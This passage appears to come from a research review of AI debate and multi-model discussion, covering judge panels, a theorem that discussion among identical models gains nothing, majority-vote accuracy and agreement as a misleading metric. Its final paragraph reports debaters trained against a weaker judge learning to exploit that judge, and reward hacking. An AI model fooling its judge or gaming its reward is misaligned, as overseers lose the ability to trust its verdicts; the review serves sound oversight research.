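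The researchers gave most members the true belief in half of the panels and the false belief in the other half, so deferring to the majority was as likely to lead to a wrong answer as a right one. Minority judges with the true belief gave up right answers 25.8% of the time, while those with the false belief switched to the right answer 17.7% of the time.

Discussion did not make people more accurate either. In Carro and colleagues' human panels, accuracy was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the panel discussed it, while average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. Combining verdicts without discussion looked more useful. When the researchers grouped people who had judged the same debate into threes, the majority verdict was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it.

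### Why discussion among models may gain nothing

Debate among models has no assigned sides. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect little from it. In the paper's theory, each model keeps a weight for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the model reads the group's answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears.

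Let *p* be a model's chance of giving the right answer and *A* its total weight. It reads *n* answers, each of which is right with an average chance of *q*. On average, *nq* of them are right, so:

Expected new chance = (*Ap* + *nq*) / (*A* + *n*).

The theorem's symmetry assumption is that *q* equals *p*. In that case, the result is *p*, and the model's chance of being right is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next round equals its present value. Identical models that all read one another's answers satisfy this assumption.

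For example, a model with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one has a 60% chance of being right. If it reads five answers from models in the same state and all five are right, its chance rises to 80%. If none are right, its chance falls to 30%. Averaged over every possible mix of answers, weighted by how likely each mix is, its chance stays at 60%.

Mixing strong and weak models doesn't necessarily help. Suppose one model has an 80% chance of being right and four have a 55% chance, and each has a total weight of 5. After one round, the strong model's expected chance is 70% and each weak model's is 57.5%. The weak models' combined gain equals the strong model's loss, so the group's average is still 60%. Choi and colleagues prove a related result for mixed groups.

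The theorem depends on its rule for adding weight. A right answer adds as much weight as a wrong one, whatever reasons are given for them, so a good argument has no advantage in the theory. The theorem therefore shows what happens if models only count one another's answers. Experiments are needed to determine whether real models do more than that.

In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the average accuracy of individual models stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theory predicts, but the group's vote became less accurate. Without any discussion, the vote among five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was correct 76.9% of the time on average across seven tests. When every model read every answer in each round, the vote's accuracy was 73.8% after two rounds, 71.1% after three and 70.5% after five.

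Discussion can make a majority vote less accurate even if no individual model becomes less accurate, because voting works best when the models make different mistakes. On a question with two options, a majority of five independent models, each with a 60% chance of being right, is right 68% of the time. If discussion brings all five to the same answer without changing their individual chances, the vote is right only 60% of the time.

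### Breaking the symmetry

For discussion to improve a group's average accuracy, right answers must be more influential than wrong ones, or harder to give up. Choi and colleagues first used the answer key to freeze a model's answer as soon as it was right. On formal logic questions, accuracy after five rounds rose from 50.0% to 68.3%. Using the answer key in this way also inflated some early results on self-correction, and it is impossible when the answer is unknown.

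They then used the majority answer in place of the answer key. In one version, models kept any answer that matched the majority. In another, each model had a 30% chance of adopting the majority's answer. Both raised the two-round average from 73.3% to about 76.3%, still slightly below the 76.9% from voting without discussion.

Confidence could help if models with right answers were surer of them and others took that into account. In Carro and colleagues' panels of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges who gave way were a little less confident than those who held firm (77.8 against 80.8 out of 100). But minority judges with the true belief gave way more often than those with the false belief, even though they were more confident. Among people, weighting each vote by the voter's confidence produced the highest final accuracy, 65.3%. It also raised the accuracy of the vote before the debate, so the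 gain from debate was 19.4 points, the same as with equal votes.

There is better evidence that diversity helps. When Carro and colleagues used several different models in panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of only Claude Sonnet 4, it lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 48.1%. Judges in the minority also changed their answers more sensibly in the mixed panels, giving up wrong answers 27.8% of the time and right ones 11.1%. The judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, so it isn't clear whether the models or the personas made the difference. Some of the other models had also been better judges than Claude Sonnet 4 in the single-judge tests.

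Choi and colleagues found no consistent benefit from personas alone. On medical questions, models playing different professionals scored 84.2% after two rounds of discussion, compared with 82.4% for a vote without discussion. On school maths problems, the score was 80.3% with discussion and 93.7% with the vote.

Training is the most direct approach, because it can reward a model for changing its answer only when the new one is better. The balanced training that helped models respond to pushback does this for conversations between models. Other researchers have trained one model to write answers and another to criticise them, and report better results than debate without this training. Those gains also need to be compared with a vote over the first answers.

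### Right answers lost in discussion

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) studied groups of three drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which was the weakest. They compared each group's majority vote before discussion with its vote after two rounds.

| Questions | Groups that got worse | Groups that improved | Largest fall | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
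| CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 10 | 0 | −8.0 points | None |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 7 | 3 | −12.0 points | +5.6 points |
| School maths | 4 | 6 | −6.8 points | +4.4 points |

Many of these changes are small compared with their margins of error, especially for groups made up mostly of GPT-4o-mini. The larger drops were in groups with at least one weak model. A group of one Llama and two Mistrals, for example, fell from 40.0% to 28.0% on the exam questions.

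Wynn and colleagues found that individual models changed their answers from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. This means accuracy fell overall, but it doesn't show that the models found wrong answers more convincing, because a model that starts mostly right has more right answers to lose than errors to correct.

Models were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other member of the group shared it. Wynn and colleagues attribute this to social influence, which fits the behaviour of minority judges in Carro and colleagues' panels. But a question that only one model gets right is probably hard, and that model may have been unsure to begin with. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing the same model the same question with invented answers from its peers, some agreeing with it and some disagreeing.

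Instructing models to maximise a reward for correct answers did not significantly reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases they became more common. Such an instruction evidently doesn't help a model identify the correct answer.

### Agreement is a count

Agreement among models can be measured without an answer key, and it can rise whether the group is moving towards the truth or away from it. Suppose three of five models give a wrong answer and two give the right one. If the two switch to the majority's answer, agreement rises from 60% to 100% and the right answers disappear. If the three had been right, the same switch would have made all five right. In both cases, the majority answer is the same before and after the switch.

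Copying the majority can also make discussion look better than it is. If every model always does this, the average model's accuracy after discussion equals the accuracy of a majority vote over the first answers. A study that compares single models with models after discussion may therefore report a gain that the vote would have produced without any discussion.

Agreement is good evidence that an answer is right when the models answer independently. If five models each have a 60% chance of being right on a two-option question and all independently give the same first answer, that answer is right 88% of the time. If the minority always copies the majority, the models will always end up unanimous, and their answer will be right 68% of the time.

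A single judge's consistency is a count of the same kind, since a judge could consistently give the wrong answer to a factual question. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, the judge picked the same side of a scenario in 78–86% of repeated trials, depending on the format. The paper suggests that the judge's prior views influenced many of its verdicts.

### What the claims for debate rest on

| Claim | Main evidence |
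|---|---|
| Debate misleads people less than a consultant who is wrong half the time | Judge accuracy, with right-to-wrong changes counted separately in two studies |
| Debate is better than the judge answering alone | Judge accuracy, mainly when the debaters know something the judge doesn't |
| More persuasive debaters make judges more accurate | Wins and judge accuracy together, with a smaller effect outside reading questions |
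| Models argue more persuasively for positions they favour | Wins alone |
| Consultancy changes more minds than debate | Changed answers, while accuracy favours debate |
| Discussion brings a group of models to a shared answer | Agreement alone |
| Discussion makes a group's answers more accurate | Accuracy, but often no better than a vote without discussion |

The first three claims rest mostly on studies of debaters that were prompted to argue, not trained to win. Those studies leave out training, a central part of the 2018 proposal, which gives a system many chances to discover what fools the judge. Carro and colleagues describe two studies from 2026 that begin to examine it. Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker model as the judge and raised accuracy on maths problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues found that, compared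 with standard training on AI feedback, training with debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task properly. Evaluators should check the judge's verdicts against an answer key throughout training, because a debater's win rate will also rise if it learns to fool the judge.
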